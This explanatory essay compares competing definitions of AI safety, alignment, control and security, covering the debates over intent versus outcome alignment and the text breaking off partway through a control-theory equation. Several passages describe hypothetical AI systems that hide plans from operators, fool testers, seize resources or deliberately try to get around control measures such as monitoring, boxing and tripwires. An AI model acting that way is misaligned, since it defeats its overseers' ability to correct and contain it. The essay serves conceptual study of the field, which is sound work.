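# Competing definitions of AI safety, alignment, control and security, and what each leaves out

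## Four terms and the ways to divide a field

AI safety, AI alignment, AI control and AI security are four names for work on preventing harm from artificial intelligence. Researchers, companies and governments use all four but have never agreed on how they relate. Some writers use safety for the whole field and treat the rest as parts of it. Others treat security as a separate field, or define alignment so broadly that it covers nearly everything. Comparing these usages requires some background on present AI systems and on how classifications work.

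Developers build today's leading AI systems from neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. Nobody writes out the network's behaviour as instructions. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections (the weights) when the network makes mistakes. In post-training, the developer refines the network, for example by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising ones they don't. Examples and rewards shape behaviour only indirectly, so a system can do well in training and still do things the developer never wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training in more detail. It also distinguishes the model, which is the network itself, from the system, which is the product with its filters, interface and links to other software.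 Remedies can change the model or the parts of the system around it.

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human oversight, using tools such as a web browser. Definitions of this term agree fairly well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda on which more than 100 conference participants from 13 countries gave feedback, defines it in almost the same words as the international experts.

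The definitions of catastrophic and existential risk are less settled. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. Existential risks include extinction, a permanent loss of power to AI systems, and a totalitarian regime that nobody could remove. The glossary of *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) covers both kinds in a single entry, for widespread harms that are hard to reverse and might threaten humanity's long-term survival. The entry defines these risks by severity but also lists their main sources, including self-replication and loss of control over highly autonomous systems. That list omits mass unemployment that destabilises whole economies, which Grey and Segerie count as a possible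 catastrophe.

### A working sense for each word

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines all four terms. Safety is the property of being unlikely to cause harm through malicious misuse or malfunction. Alignment is a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Control is the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by halting it. Security is resilience to technical interference, such as a cyberattack or a leak of the model's source code.

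Writers disagree about how to define all four terms. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, propose limiting safety to unintended harm and treating deliberate attacks as a matter of security. For alignment, the international experts leave open whether the intentions that count are those of the developer, the user, a community or society as a whole. The Singapore glossary defines alignment as the activity of creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, while the international glossary defines it as a property of a system. The Singapore glossary uses "control" to mean monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed, but many researchers now use "AI control" more narrowly, for measures meant to prevent serious harm even if the system is misaligned. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, extend security beyond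 protecting AI systems to include how AI changes the threats that everyone else faces. A note to the Singapore table acknowledges that other writers' definitions are not equivalent and says that the table fixes usage only for its own document.

The terms are not interchangeable. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that misaligned future AI agents with general intelligence would pose catastrophic risks, and that even aligned ones would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans. A system that faithfully does what its user wants will also help a user who wants to do something terrible. So alignment, at least in the sense of serving whoever gives the instructions, does not guarantee safety, and some techniques that improve alignment may make a system less safe.

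Other terms in the field have the same problem. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks into a database that they keep updating. They found the same name used for different problems and different names used for the same problem. A "privacy" risk, for example, can be a model leaking personal details from its training data or it can be government surveillance. Someone working on one may have nothing useful to offer on the other.

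### How categories relate, and what they sort by

A taxonomy can place one category inside another. If security lies inside safety, every security failure is also a safety failure, but many safety failures are not security failures. Some researchers arrange the two this way, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. This arrangement ensures that the outer category covers everything in the inner one. However, the outer term then conveys little, so a government that funds "safety" in this sense might be paying for intrusion detection or for moral philosophy.

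A field can also be divided into separate categories, with a rule that assigns each case to exactly one. Lin and colleagues want to divide safety from security this way, according to intent. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message. Noise on the line may corrupt it by accident, and a checksum (a short number that Alice computes from the text and sends along) lets Bob notice. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who alters the message on purpose, because she can compute a new one for the altered text. Alice instead needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob. The damage to the message may be the same in both cases, but the defences have little in common.

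That is a good reason to keep two sets of tools, but the intent may not be clear in every case. Slattery and colleagues applied a similar rule to the risks in their database, allowing each risk one value for intent. They counted any expected outcome of pursuing a goal as intentional, which is broader than malice. They coded 35% of the risks as intentional and 35% as unintentional, leaving about 30% whose intent was unclear from the source. That share may reflect careless risk lists as much as any weakness in the rule. Still, anyone who insists on exclusive categories will need one for leftover cases, and it may be large.

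Overlapping lists allow one risk to appear under several headings. Slattery and colleagues have a second scheme of this kind, with seven domains of harm and 24 subdomains. Overlap does little harm in a checklist, where at worst somebody reads the same item twice. It causes more trouble in accounting, because an agency that adds up incidents or money under overlapping headings will get more than the true total, and two teams can each report progress on the same problem. None of the three arrangements guarantees completeness. The frameworks in the database covered an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains.

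How categories relate is one choice. What puts a case into a category is another, and writers on AI use at least five rules:

- The outcome to be avoided, such as injury, discrimination or the loss of privacy.
- The cause of the harm. Grey and Segerie distinguish people who use AI to do harm, AI systems that pursue goals people did not intend, and effects of AI on whole societies that no single actor intended.
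- The presence of an actor with bad intent, which is Lin and colleagues' rule.
- The method, meaning the kind of work that would reduce the risk. The Singapore agenda groups research into risk assessment, development, control after deployment, and the resilience of society.
- The severity of the harm, from one person's loss up to human extinction.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) collects further dimensions from earlier work, including reversibility, geographic scale and timeframe. Writers also combine different rules for dividing the field. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) names its categories after causes, such as misuse and misalignment, but its stated reason for grouping harms this way is that similar measures can address the harms in each group.

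By these rules, the four terms do not belong in one list because they name different kinds of things. Safety is an outcome. Alignment concerns a cause, namely what the system is disposed to do with its abilities. Security starts from an adversary, and control is a method. Asking whether a project is "safety or control" is a bit like asking whether a patient has pneumonia or is taking antibiotics. None of the four terms specifies severity, so writers add "catastrophic" or "existential", or use "safety" only for the worst cases without saying so.

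### A delivery robot

Suppose a courier firm uses an AI agent to direct its pavement robots, and trained the agent with rewards for quick deliveries. A man who dislikes the robots tapes a forged notice to a lamp post saying that the pavement is closed to pedestrians and robots may travel at full speed. One robot reads the notice through its camera, speeds up and breaks a pedestrian's wrist. An employee watching the fleet presses the stop button too late.

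| Sorting rule | Question | Where the injury goes |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | What harm occurred? | Bodily injury, so a safety failure |
| Cause | What went wrong? | The man's trick (misuse) or training that rewarded speed over care (misalignment) |
| Bad intent | Did somebody interfere on purpose? | Yes, so a security failure |
| Method | What would have helped? | Better training (alignment), a faster shutdown (control) or a check that instructions are genuine (security) |
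| Severity | How bad was it? | One person, who recovers; outside any programme that covers only catastrophic risk |

The event is the same in every row. The row for cause is the least stable, because Grey and Segerie sort by who or what bears primary responsibility. Someone has to decide that before classifying the event, and the firm's lawyers would probably blame the man with the tape.

If there were no man, and the robot instead misread a genuine notice from old roadworks, half washed off by rain, it would move exactly as before and the pedestrian would have the same broken wrist, but the case would no longer be a security matter. That seems right for choosing a remedy, because checking whether the notice was genuine would not have helped. Lin and colleagues would treat even the first version as partly a safety matter, because they describe the hijacking of an autonomous vehicle as a security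 breach that can cause a crash, and the crash as a safety failure. Their distinction separates the two kinds of threat, but a single accident can still involve both safety and security.

One way to avoid choosing a single rule is to apply several at once. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) builds a dataset of AI incidents from news reports and labels each incident by the entity that caused it, the intent, the timing, the level of risk, the domain and the subdomain. The robot incident would get six labels, and a reader could search by any of them. This improves on a single list, but each incident gets only one label per heading, so a classifier would still have to label either the man or the robot as the cause of the broken wrist.

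### Why the boundaries matter

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) draw on sociologists of science to explain why the boundaries of a discipline matter. They argue that boundaries shape what researchers must read, who works with whom and which trends colleagues take seriously. Boundaries also settle whom outsiders regard as an expert and invite into political discussion. Both effects grow, they argue, as journals, departments and funding bodies build the boundaries into their own structure. How far this has happened in AI is an empirical question, but the mechanism is easy to see in documents that set a scope.

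The Singapore agenda, for example, covers general-purpose AI and leaves out narrow systems such as self-driving cars, so it covers the delivery robot only if the robot's agent runs on a general-purpose model. The agenda also excludes research on AI policy, such as a study of whether cities should license these robots. The Google DeepMind strategy concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It leaves ordinary mistakes to standard safety engineering, such as testing, and treats structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and systems, as a much bigger category in which each risk often needs its own approach. These choices are defensible because no team can work on everything, but they assume that someone else is working on what is left out.

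People who draw these distinctions also expect them to affect funding. Lin and colleagues argue that separating safety from security would, among other benefits, help funding agencies and foundations allocate money better. Gekker and colleagues made harmonised terminology one of the priorities of their security agenda, which they drew up with help from more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts. Several of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI developers and governments. They disclose that adopting their recommendations could expand the market for those services. RAND, the research institute responsible for the review process, asked independent reviewers to check whether such interests had influenced the text.

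## Alignment as good outcomes and alignment as good intentions

Writers on AI use "alignment" in two main senses. The broad one, outcome alignment, covers everything needed for running an advanced AI to have good results. The narrow one, intent alignment, requires only that the AI is trying to do what its operator wants, whether or not it succeeds. The operator is the person or organisation the AI acts for. An AI that means well but makes a terrible mistake is aligned in the narrow sense but not in the broad one. Both senses come from a small circle of people who argued with one another online in the 2010s and never agreed on who had changed the meaning.

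### How the word arose

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, used to call its subject "Friendly AI". One MIRI insider says the institute always meant the name to cover the full technical problem of making powerful AI systems safe and pointing them at chosen tasks. But "friendly" suggested that the whole problem was loading the right values into a machine, so MIRI wanted a more neutral word. It introduced "alignment" in coordination with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had coined the phrase "value alignment problem". The same insider says Russell had a different use in mind and MIRI failed to clear this up with him.

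Around the end of 2014, a MIRI research agenda called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Yudkowsky (2015), in *AI alignment*, an entry for the online encyclopedia Arbital, gave the broad definition that people still argue about: the study of how to develop very capable machines such that "running them produces good outcomes in the real world". He left "good" and "advanced agent" as placeholders because people disagreed about both. This definition also covers the debate over how fast an AI's abilities might grow once it passes certain thresholds. Russell's term "value alignment" became the name for one part of the field, matching an AI's preferences to human ones. A copy of the entry on the forum LessWrong, which Yudkowsky and others last edited in February 2025, has the same definition.

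The entry also explains that "alignment" was meant to suggest pointing, as engineers have to point a rocket. Yudkowsky thought that "control problem", the older term for coping with an AI whose preferences may differ from its makers', sounded as though the rocket was already heading the wrong way and somebody had to wrestle with it. "AI safety" sounded to him like an optional extra, whereas bridge builders have no separate theory for keeping bridges up.

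Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, had been writing about "AI control", following Nick Bostrom's term, when Rob Bensinger of MIRI emailed about a dozen people who often used these words. Bensinger suggested "AI alignment" as a synonym for Bostrom's control problem. He later clarified that he meant only the problem between humans and the AI they build, not the problem of humans who cannot trust one another. Christiano went along with the group. On 7 April 2018 he published *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018), which gives the narrow definition: an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He now calls this "intent alignment".

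### Who changed the meaning

In February 2023 David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who works on reducing existential risks from AI, asked people to reserve "alignment" for intent alignment, which means getting AI to try to do what we want. Some people used the word for getting AI to actually do what we want, which he thought described most AI research. Others used it as a new name for the community working on existential risks, which bothered him more because it suggested that intent alignment was the only way to keep humanity safe.

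Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, blamed Christiano for most of the confusion, though he thought it was probably unintentional. Dai argued that "alignment" clearly had a broad, if not very precise, meaning when it came into use, and that Christiano then gave it a narrower one. Dai cited the Arbital entry and a few other early definitions as evidence. In an earlier exchange, he had found a 2017 definition by Christiano himself that also seemed broader than the 2018 version.

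Christiano disagreed. He argued that MIRI's first definition was about the goals a system pursues, and that nearly every problem people discussed under the heading of alignment also counted as intent alignment. He added that Bensinger had suggested the word to him as a replacement for "control", which nobody took to cover everything. He first thought the Arbital entry came later than all this, then conceded that he had misread its date and that it was older than his own usage. He still granted only that some people had used the word broadly.

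The documents partly support each of them. The Arbital entry dates from March 2015, but Dai could not easily retrieve the original text, and the earliest version he could show was a screenshot of an edit from January 2017. That is still more than a year before Christiano's post, so a broad definition was public first. But the word had no agreed meaning. The 2014 phrase can support either side, since "pursues" is about what a system aims at and "beneficial" is about how things turn out. Dai gave the example of an operator who is mistaken about their own values and wants something harmful. An AI that tries to oblige is aligned by Christiano's definition, but it isn't pursuing a beneficial goal. Christiano says in his postscript that he had earlier used "the alignment problem" for building AI that shares human values, which included working out what those values are, so he did narrow his own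 usage.

The MIRI insider thinks the narrow sense spread because Russell and Christiano promoted it, and that the word "alignment" doesn't require it. Two countries can be aligned for a while without caring about each other, and so can the parts of an engine.

### The case for judging by results

People who defend the broad sense want "alignment" to refer to what they care about, which is good outcomes. The insider argues that an AI's intentions are at best a loose proxy for those outcomes, and that researchers who define a neat technical problem may lose sight of its purpose. That risk used to be worth taking, because a crisp problem attracted talent to a field that most people ignored. Now that more people take the danger seriously, the insider thinks it matters more to direct researchers to the most important problems.

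Christiano himself supplied good examples of how an AI with the right intentions could end in disaster. In 2018 he put a list of cases to Bensinger and said that he would call none of them alignment problems. They included these:

- Someone credibly threatens to blow up the world, and the AI gives in when it should not have.
- The AI has to decide how hard to fight for its operator's values, and it accepts a risk of extinction that the operator would, on reflection, find far too high.
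- Under pressure from competitors, the AI makes a binding agreement that its operator later recognises as a bad one.
- The AI understands consciousness no better than we do, and it runs simulations that contain a catastrophic amount of suffering.

The AI means well in every case. Christiano leaves these problems out because he thinks we would face them whether or not we built AI, and that solving them probably takes different methods from building an AI that won't kill us outright. That may be true, and it is a reason to divide the work, but somebody still has to solve them. A person who hears that alignment is "solved" is unlikely to realize that the AI could still give the world away under threat.

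The broad sense also leaves the choice of method open. The MIRI insider counts it as alignment research to make an AI too socially inept to think of deceiving its operators while keeping it superhumanly good at engineering. The insider also counts limiting the abilities of an AI known to be hostile so that cooperation becomes its best option, but not cutting the computer off from the internet, because that changes only the AI's surroundings. A critic in the same discussion found it odd to call an AI aligned if it might "desperately crave murdering all of us" but couldn't get away with it. The insider replied that plenty of political alliances are like that. That is true, but such alliances tend to last only as long as the balance of power does, and an AI's power may grow.

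The philosopher Joe Carlsmith goes further in *What is it to solve the alignment problem*. His definition of a solution doesn't assume that AI systems share our values, which he admits is "somewhat deviant". But it requires more than survival, because people might handle superintelligent AI agents (agents far more capable than any human) without getting their main benefits. He thinks that may not be enough in the long run if people need those benefits to stay on a safe path. By this standard, a world full of untrustworthy but useful AI systems could count as a solution.

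### The objection that it covers everything

Christiano thinks the Arbital definition is "extremely bad" because it is so broad. Most people who work on AI believe that their work helps it turn out well, and if they are right, the definition counts that work as alignment research. It would then cover AI ethics, spreading the gains from AI more fairly, and making AI more capable, if more capable systems produce better outcomes. In an earlier exchange, he gave the example of someone who studies which high-energy physics experiments could cause a catastrophe and passes the answer to an AI so that it won't run them by accident. That person has made good outcomes more likely, and so is doing alignment under this definition. Christiano adds that people who define the word so broadly can't complain, as Yudkowsky and others do, when others use it for things they consider unimportant.

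Dai tried to answer the rest by limiting which problems count. He would include only problems that AI makes much worse and problems that have other causes but could best be solved by a choice in AI design. That excludes most of physics, though perhaps not the dangerous experiments if AI makes them more likely.

Another defender of outcome alignment admitted that the definition fails to separate alignment from capabilities, and proposed a test. Under this test, work is about capabilities to the extent that it makes harder results achievable, and about alignment to the extent that it helps select better results among equally difficult ones. Teaching a system to design new drugs would be capabilities work, while getting it to design a cure when it could as easily design a poison would be alignment work. The test works well for research on a single system, but it does not exclude AI ethics or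 moral philosophy, since both are concerned with which results are better.

Dai wants alignment to include moral philosophy, but MIRI seems to have been less sure. According to Christiano, Bensinger had asked for a term that would let people work on engineering questions without getting drawn into debates about bad actors or ordinary moral philosophy. Bensinger's own 2018 definition is a compromise. Under it, the task is to find a way to use very advanced AI for at least some ambitious things without inadvertently causing anything terrible according to the operator's stated and unstated preferences. Good intentions are therefore not enough, but the only result the definition requires is that disaster be avoided. If the developers overlook something, the system should fail gracefully. The definition does not cover disagreements among humans.

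A contributor to *Don't call it AI alignment*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a similar position, using "AGI existential safety" for the whole effort and "AI alignment" for the technical side of getting good outcomes. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what humans can. The contributor concedes that this usage conflicts with Russell's and Christiano's, and that intent alignment covers many of the core challenges.

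### What intent alignment requires

Christiano explains his definition with a human assistant who is trying their hardest to do what a person, H, wants. The assistant might misunderstand an instruction, miss a side effect because they don't know enough about the world, or foresee one without realising that H would mind. They might even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. None of these mistakes would make them less aligned with H, because the word describes their motives. Learning everything about H would likewise make them better at the job but no more aligned. It may make no sense to call a system aligned or unaligned if it can't recognise H or communicate with H.

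The phrase "trying to do what H wants" is ambiguous, and Christiano uses a distinction from philosophy to say which meaning he intends. Suppose the AI goes to buy apples because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges.

On the *de re* reading (roughly, "about the thing"), we first identify what H wants and then ask whether the AI is trying to get it. H wants oranges but the AI is trying to get apples, so it isn't trying to do what H wants and isn't aligned.

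Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading ("about what is said"), in which the AI's aim is literally "whatever H wants". The AI has that aim, so it is aligned despite its false belief about fruit.

If somebody phoned an AI on its way to the shop and told it that H prefers oranges, it would change its plan if it were aligned *de dicto*, but would still buy apples if it simply wanted H to have apples. Before the call, the two kinds of AI would behave identically. Conversely, an AI with a fixed urge to buy oranges for everyone would satisfy the *de re* reading by luck.

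An aligned AI also tries to do what H wants when it is unsure of H's preferences. Whether it should ask about the fruit depends on how much the choice matters to H, how sure the AI already is and how annoying H finds questions. The AI can misjudge this too, for instance by keeping quiet when H would have welcomed the interruption.

### What it leaves out, and why

Christiano wants a word for getting an AI to try to do the right thing, separate from "understanding what humans want" and "solving philosophy". The largest omission from this definition is the question of what the right thing is. An aligned AI will look for answers to these questions but may fail, and the definition doesn't cover its moral and psychological errors or gaps in its knowledge. It also excludes locking an AI in a secure box, because a box helps people cope with an AI whose preferences differ from theirs, while alignment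 avoids the difference in the first place.

In the comments, he listed further problems that only the broadest definition would include. Society's values may drift in ways we would regret. AI might speed up dangerous technology more than it speeds up diplomacy or philosophy. It could make social control easier, or give a small group with a lot of resources the means to destroy the world.

Christiano gave two reasons for the narrow boundary: the omitted problems are much less urgent, and they probably need quite different techniques. He later put rough numbers on the first reason. He put the chance that AI would be solidly superhuman within 20 years of subjective time at more than one in three, and thought that in those cases misalignment would destroy perhaps 20% of the total value of the future. A third of 20% gives an expected loss of almost 7%, or about 0.3% for each of the 20 years. He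 thought trying to influence how society's values change was maybe ten times less cost-effective than working on alignment. He said these numbers are guesses, and there is no simple argument behind them.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made a better case for the boundary than the post does. A common approach splits the problem into defining the behaviour we want and building something that optimises for it, but an AI that optimises hard for a slightly wrong definition can do enormous damage. Shah reads Christiano as splitting the problem into motivation and competence instead. A system that is trying to help will still make mistakes, but it is much less likely to make one that wipes out humanity. People also seem able to solve the motivation half, since most of us can imagine somebody who sincerely wants to help us, but not somebody who knows the best possible action for every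 goal we have.

Shah illustrated the intent alignment strategy with a coin. Someone will toss it 21 times, and you have to say whether there were more heads than tails. Machine A is easy to build but misreports each toss with a probability of 1%. Machine B is perfect, but you have only a 50% chance of finishing it in time. You would get the right answer about 97% of the time with machine A, and 75% of the time with machine B if you guess whenever it isn't ready. Intent alignment is supposed to be like machine A, a partial solution that people can finish. Shah didn't offer the numbers as a model of AI risk, and his critics dispute whether the real odds look like this.

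### Urgent problems that good motives don't solve

Dai accepted that distinguishing motivation from competence could be useful, but objected that the distinction does not separate urgent problems from less urgent ones. Some of the problems that worry him most are classed as competence problems, which makes them sound like details.

His main example is that AI systems that mean well could corrupt human values. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike the ones they learned from, and human judgement may have the same weakness. A helpful AI could give people so much power, so quickly, that their moral development couldn't keep up. It could invent pleasures even harder to resist than today's most addictive games. It could search for ways to improve our lives and find ones that appeal to us only because of our blind spots. If we asked for its honest opinion on a moral question, it might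 give an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. People may also need protection from other people's AI systems, which could manipulate them on purpose.

Shah replied that a well-motivated AI would probably see that it should help us understand our values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until we do. Dai doubted that the argument could rely so heavily on "irreversible", because what counts as irreversible depends on what you value. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering might count every year not spent stopping space colonisation as an irreversible loss. An AI that is very unsure of its operator's values would have trouble finding any action that is safe in this sense. Shah was less confident about protecting people from manipulation, since that takes skill and people may need the protection before the AI has acquired it. He expected the problem to arise later.

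Christiano conceded that it is bad to use a definition to promote or demote research, and that he shouldn't have given urgency as a reason in the post, though he kept his view of what is urgent. Dai thought corrupted values and badly motivated AI were comparable dangers. In practice, the two disagreed less than their argument over the word suggests. Dai guessed that about 20 people were working full-time on motivation and nobody on corrupted values, and said that even a risk ten times smaller would deserve two. Christiano agreed that the ratio was about right.

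Dai also complained that, even when everybody knew which definition was in use, saying "alignment" in Christiano's sense made him feel as if he was endorsing Christiano's priorities. The word sounds like the name of the whole problem, so whatever falls outside Christiano's definition sounds secondary.

### What an AI is trying to do

Christiano calls his definition "extremely imprecise", partly because it isn't clear how to apply words like "intention" and "motive" to an AI system. He thinks it is a mistake to assume that a system is trying to achieve whatever its training rewarded. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but most people are not trying to maximise their number of descendants.

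The courier firm's robot, which sped up after reading a forged notice, shows why intent is hard to infer from actions. The agent directing the robot may have believed the notice and been trying to follow the firm's wishes, in which case it was intent-aligned but deceived. Or training may have given it a preference for speed, and it used the notice as an excuse. The robot moves the same way in either case. Google DeepMind's strategy raises a similar question about what the system knew, because it counts harm as misalignment only if the system causes it knowingly.

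Some cases are clear. Christiano contrasted an AI that fails to notice that its simulations might be suffering with one that waits for an opportunity to kill everyone. The first makes a moral error while trying to do what its operator wants, whereas the second hides its plan because it knows its operator would object.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, asked where being wrong about what the user wants ends and pursuing something unrelated begins. Her example was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from what they do. If its assumptions about human behaviour are bad enough, it will infer something entirely wrong and pursue that instead. Shah thought that the system, as she described it, was not intent-aligned, but admitted that the case was fuzzy. It might count as aligned under a standard that allows mistakes about what people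 want, since it was built to find that out. The answer probably depends on whether the system would accept correction.

Dai proposed a harder case, in which a perfect imitation of a person who wants to help H can consult a superintelligent question-answering system. The imitation carelessly asks a question that sets the other system working on something destructive. Shah first called this a failure of competence, because the imitation never intended any harm. Dai replied that from then on the combined system was no longer trying to do what H wants, so its motivation had failed too. Shah then said that the combined system had no single motivation to assess. Christiano concluded that the combined system is not aligned in situations where the imitation would ask such a question. That is a sensible answer, but it makes alignment a property of a system in a range of situations, so calling a system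 aligned is not very informative unless the range is specified.

Christiano expected a sharper concept to emerge as the research advanced and did not want to wait for it. Dai feared that, in the meantime, a researcher could announce progress on alignment to an audience that understood the word to mean a bigger problem, and that this could lead to policy mistakes.

"Wants" is no easier to define than "trying". People can want something now that conflicts with what they would want if they understood themselves better. For example, H might ask an AI to order cigarettes but have a deeper goal of quitting smoking. An aligned AI could therefore mean one that intends to do what H wants now, one that achieves it, one that intends to do what H would want with better self-understanding, or one that achieves that.

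| | What H wants | H's true goals |
|---|---|---|
| The AI intends it | It tries to order the cigarettes but may pick the wrong brand | It tries to help H stop smoking, perhaps with useless advice |
| The AI achieves it | The right cigarettes arrive | H stops smoking |

Participants in an online discussion of these four options disagreed about how to name them. One person put intent alignment in the top left and outcome alignment in the bottom right. A second put outcome alignment in the bottom left and treated the right-hand column as the special case in which H wants the AI to work out H's true goals. A third suggested "goal alignment" for the top right.

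Christiano uses "what H wants" to mean an idealised version of what H wants, which is hard to define, and he told Dai that adding "true" changed only the emphasis. That either moves intent alignment to the right-hand column or removes the difference between the columns. Dai, who had read the post closely and argued about it at length, said he might have understood this once and then forgotten. Newcomers are unlikely to understand it better, because "wants" normally means what someone would tell you if you asked.

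Even the bottom right of the table falls short of outcome alignment as Yudkowsky defined it, because H's true goals might be terrible for everybody else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's point about misuse applies there too.

### Alignment after language models

These arguments were all about hypothetical machines. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* (2026), Krueger describes how the use of "alignment" changed when people began to apply it to products. He recalls a researcher who told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. He says that people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to gain respectability, since it also covered ordinary problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. That diluted the term, and "alignment" became the more specific word for the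 danger of a superintelligent system going rogue. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, he noted that "alignment" had become the more popular of the two. The terms have since swapped places, and "AI safety" is often used as shorthand for existential safety.

In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* (2026), Krueger traces the change to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that predates ChatGPT. GPT-3 had learned only to predict the next word of text from the internet, so someone who typed "translate apple into French" might not get a translation. But someone who typed a list of fruits, with the French word after each and a gap after "apple", could expect "pomme". The model could translate, but it didn't reliably follow instructions. Researchers used alignment techniques to make it act as if it wanted to follow them, and then anyone could use it. Alignment, which many AI researchers had dismissed as nonsense, very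 quickly became central to their work.

Krueger recalls that for many AI researchers "alignment" came to mean getting language models to do what we want, which he distinguishes from getting them to want to do what we want. A model can fail to do what you ask because it doesn't know how, which is no evidence of bad motives, and it can give a helpful answer without having good ones. Krueger's account of the change is one person's memory of a large field, but a participant in the 2023 discussion had already complained that people in industry said "alignment" when they were fine-tuning a model to be more knowledgeable. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), an essay that deliberately leaves out hedges, also emphasises behaviour, saying that alignment is about "robust reasonable compliance" and has nothing to do with loving humanity.

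The term "intent alignment" was supposed to end the confusion, but it too has drifted and now has two meanings. Krueger's 2026 post explains it as the AI behaving as intended, and contrasts it with value alignment, in which the AI acts in accordance with your values. A translation app needs only the first, while an agent you trust to run your affairs without supervision may need the second. This distinction is useful, but Christiano defines intent alignment differently. By his definition, the AI that brings home apples is intent-aligned even though it has not behaved as intended. Elsewhere in the same post, Krueger says that alignment is only about what the AI wants.

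Krueger thinks the loose usage makes the situation look better than it is. People call a model aligned when they mean that it seems aligned to them, which leaves out assurance, the evidence that it is. They talk as if alignment were a yes-or-no matter, but every current system misbehaves sometimes and nobody knows how much is too much. They also talk as if methods that work on today's models will work on a superintelligent one, which other AI systems may have designed and which may be able to fool its testers. And they assume that solving alignment would prevent disaster, although AI systems could be faithfully aligned with companies that care about profit and gradually push people aside.

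Dai had described the same kind of error years before. Someone reads that a researcher is cautiously optimistic about alignment, remembers the Arbital definition, and concludes that the future looks better than the researcher suggested. People can also make the opposite mistake. Someone who means outcome alignment says that the problem is nowhere near solved, and a listener who uses a polite and obedient chatbot every day concludes that the speaker is unfamiliar with chatbots.

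## Control: limiting the damage a misaligned system can do

Developers who can't tell what an AI is trying to do can still limit the harm it could cause. Many researchers call this "control". The word also has older and wider meanings, some of which include alignment, so people arguing over whether control matters more than alignment may be using "control" in different senses.

### Meanings of control

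The broadest common meaning of "control" comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A lawyer may serve their own interests instead of their client's, which economists call a principal-agent problem. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading guide to the book, explains that an AI project has this problem twice. The sponsor has to get the developers to do what the sponsor wants, and the developers have to get the AI to do what they want. "The control problem" usually refers to the second problem.

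Bostrom sorts the possible solutions into two groups. Capability control limits what the AI can do. Developers could cut it off from the outside world (boxing), deprive it of information or abilities (stunting), set up its surroundings so that cooperation pays, or install tripwires that shut it down if it crosses some line. Motivation selection shapes what the AI wants. Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*, goes through four ways to do it:

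- Direct specification gives the AI explicit rules, like Isaac Asimov's law that a robot may not let a human come to harm through inaction. A literal-minded robot might obey by putting everyone into a coma.
- Domesticity gives it modest aims, such as answering questions correctly. Even this AI might seize vast resources to make sure that its answers were right.
- Indirect normativity gives it a procedure for working out what people would want if they thought about it for long enough. A small mistake in the procedure could be disastrous.
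- Augmentation starts with a being whose motives are already decent, probably a human, and makes it more intelligent. Its flaws may grow too.

An AI that is merely contained and one that is aligned might behave identically for years. If someone accidentally left the containment off, only the aligned AI would be sure to stay within the same limits.

"AI control" now usually has a narrower meaning, close to capability control alone. Wentworth (2025), in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, quotes the standard set by proponents of control, which is that developers should make sure their safety measures prevent unacceptably bad outcomes even if powerful AIs are misaligned and deliberately try to get around those measures. Broadly, these measures involve monitoring what the AI does and restricting what it can access. They aren't aimed at honest mistakes, though some would catch those too.

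A firm that runs an AI agent also has a more ordinary need to be able to stop it or give it new instructions. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, call this controllability. A controllable system stays "reliably interruptible, overridable, redirectable, and constrainable" while it is running, and works normally when nobody intervenes. The operator's reason for intervening doesn't matter. The employee who pressed the delivery robot's stop button wanted this kind of control but got it a moment too late.

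Engineers use "control" in another sense, to mean keeping a system close to a target despite disturbances, usually through feedback. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting and adjusts the heating. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) starts from this definition, then adds off-switches, override protocols and new techniques for powerful AI systems that may resist control. That is a large addition, because a thermostat doesn't have to deal with deliberate resistance. The 2025 agenda also counts research on making society more resilient as part of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives resilience its own heading, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention wasn't enough.

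Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that alignment researchers should borrow much more of the engineers' mathematics. A toy model shows how this might work. Let *w*ₜ stand for a model's weights at step *t* of its training, *u*ₜ for the correction that the training algorithm makes, and *ξ*ₜ for random noise. Then

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − *u*ₜ + *ξ*ₜ

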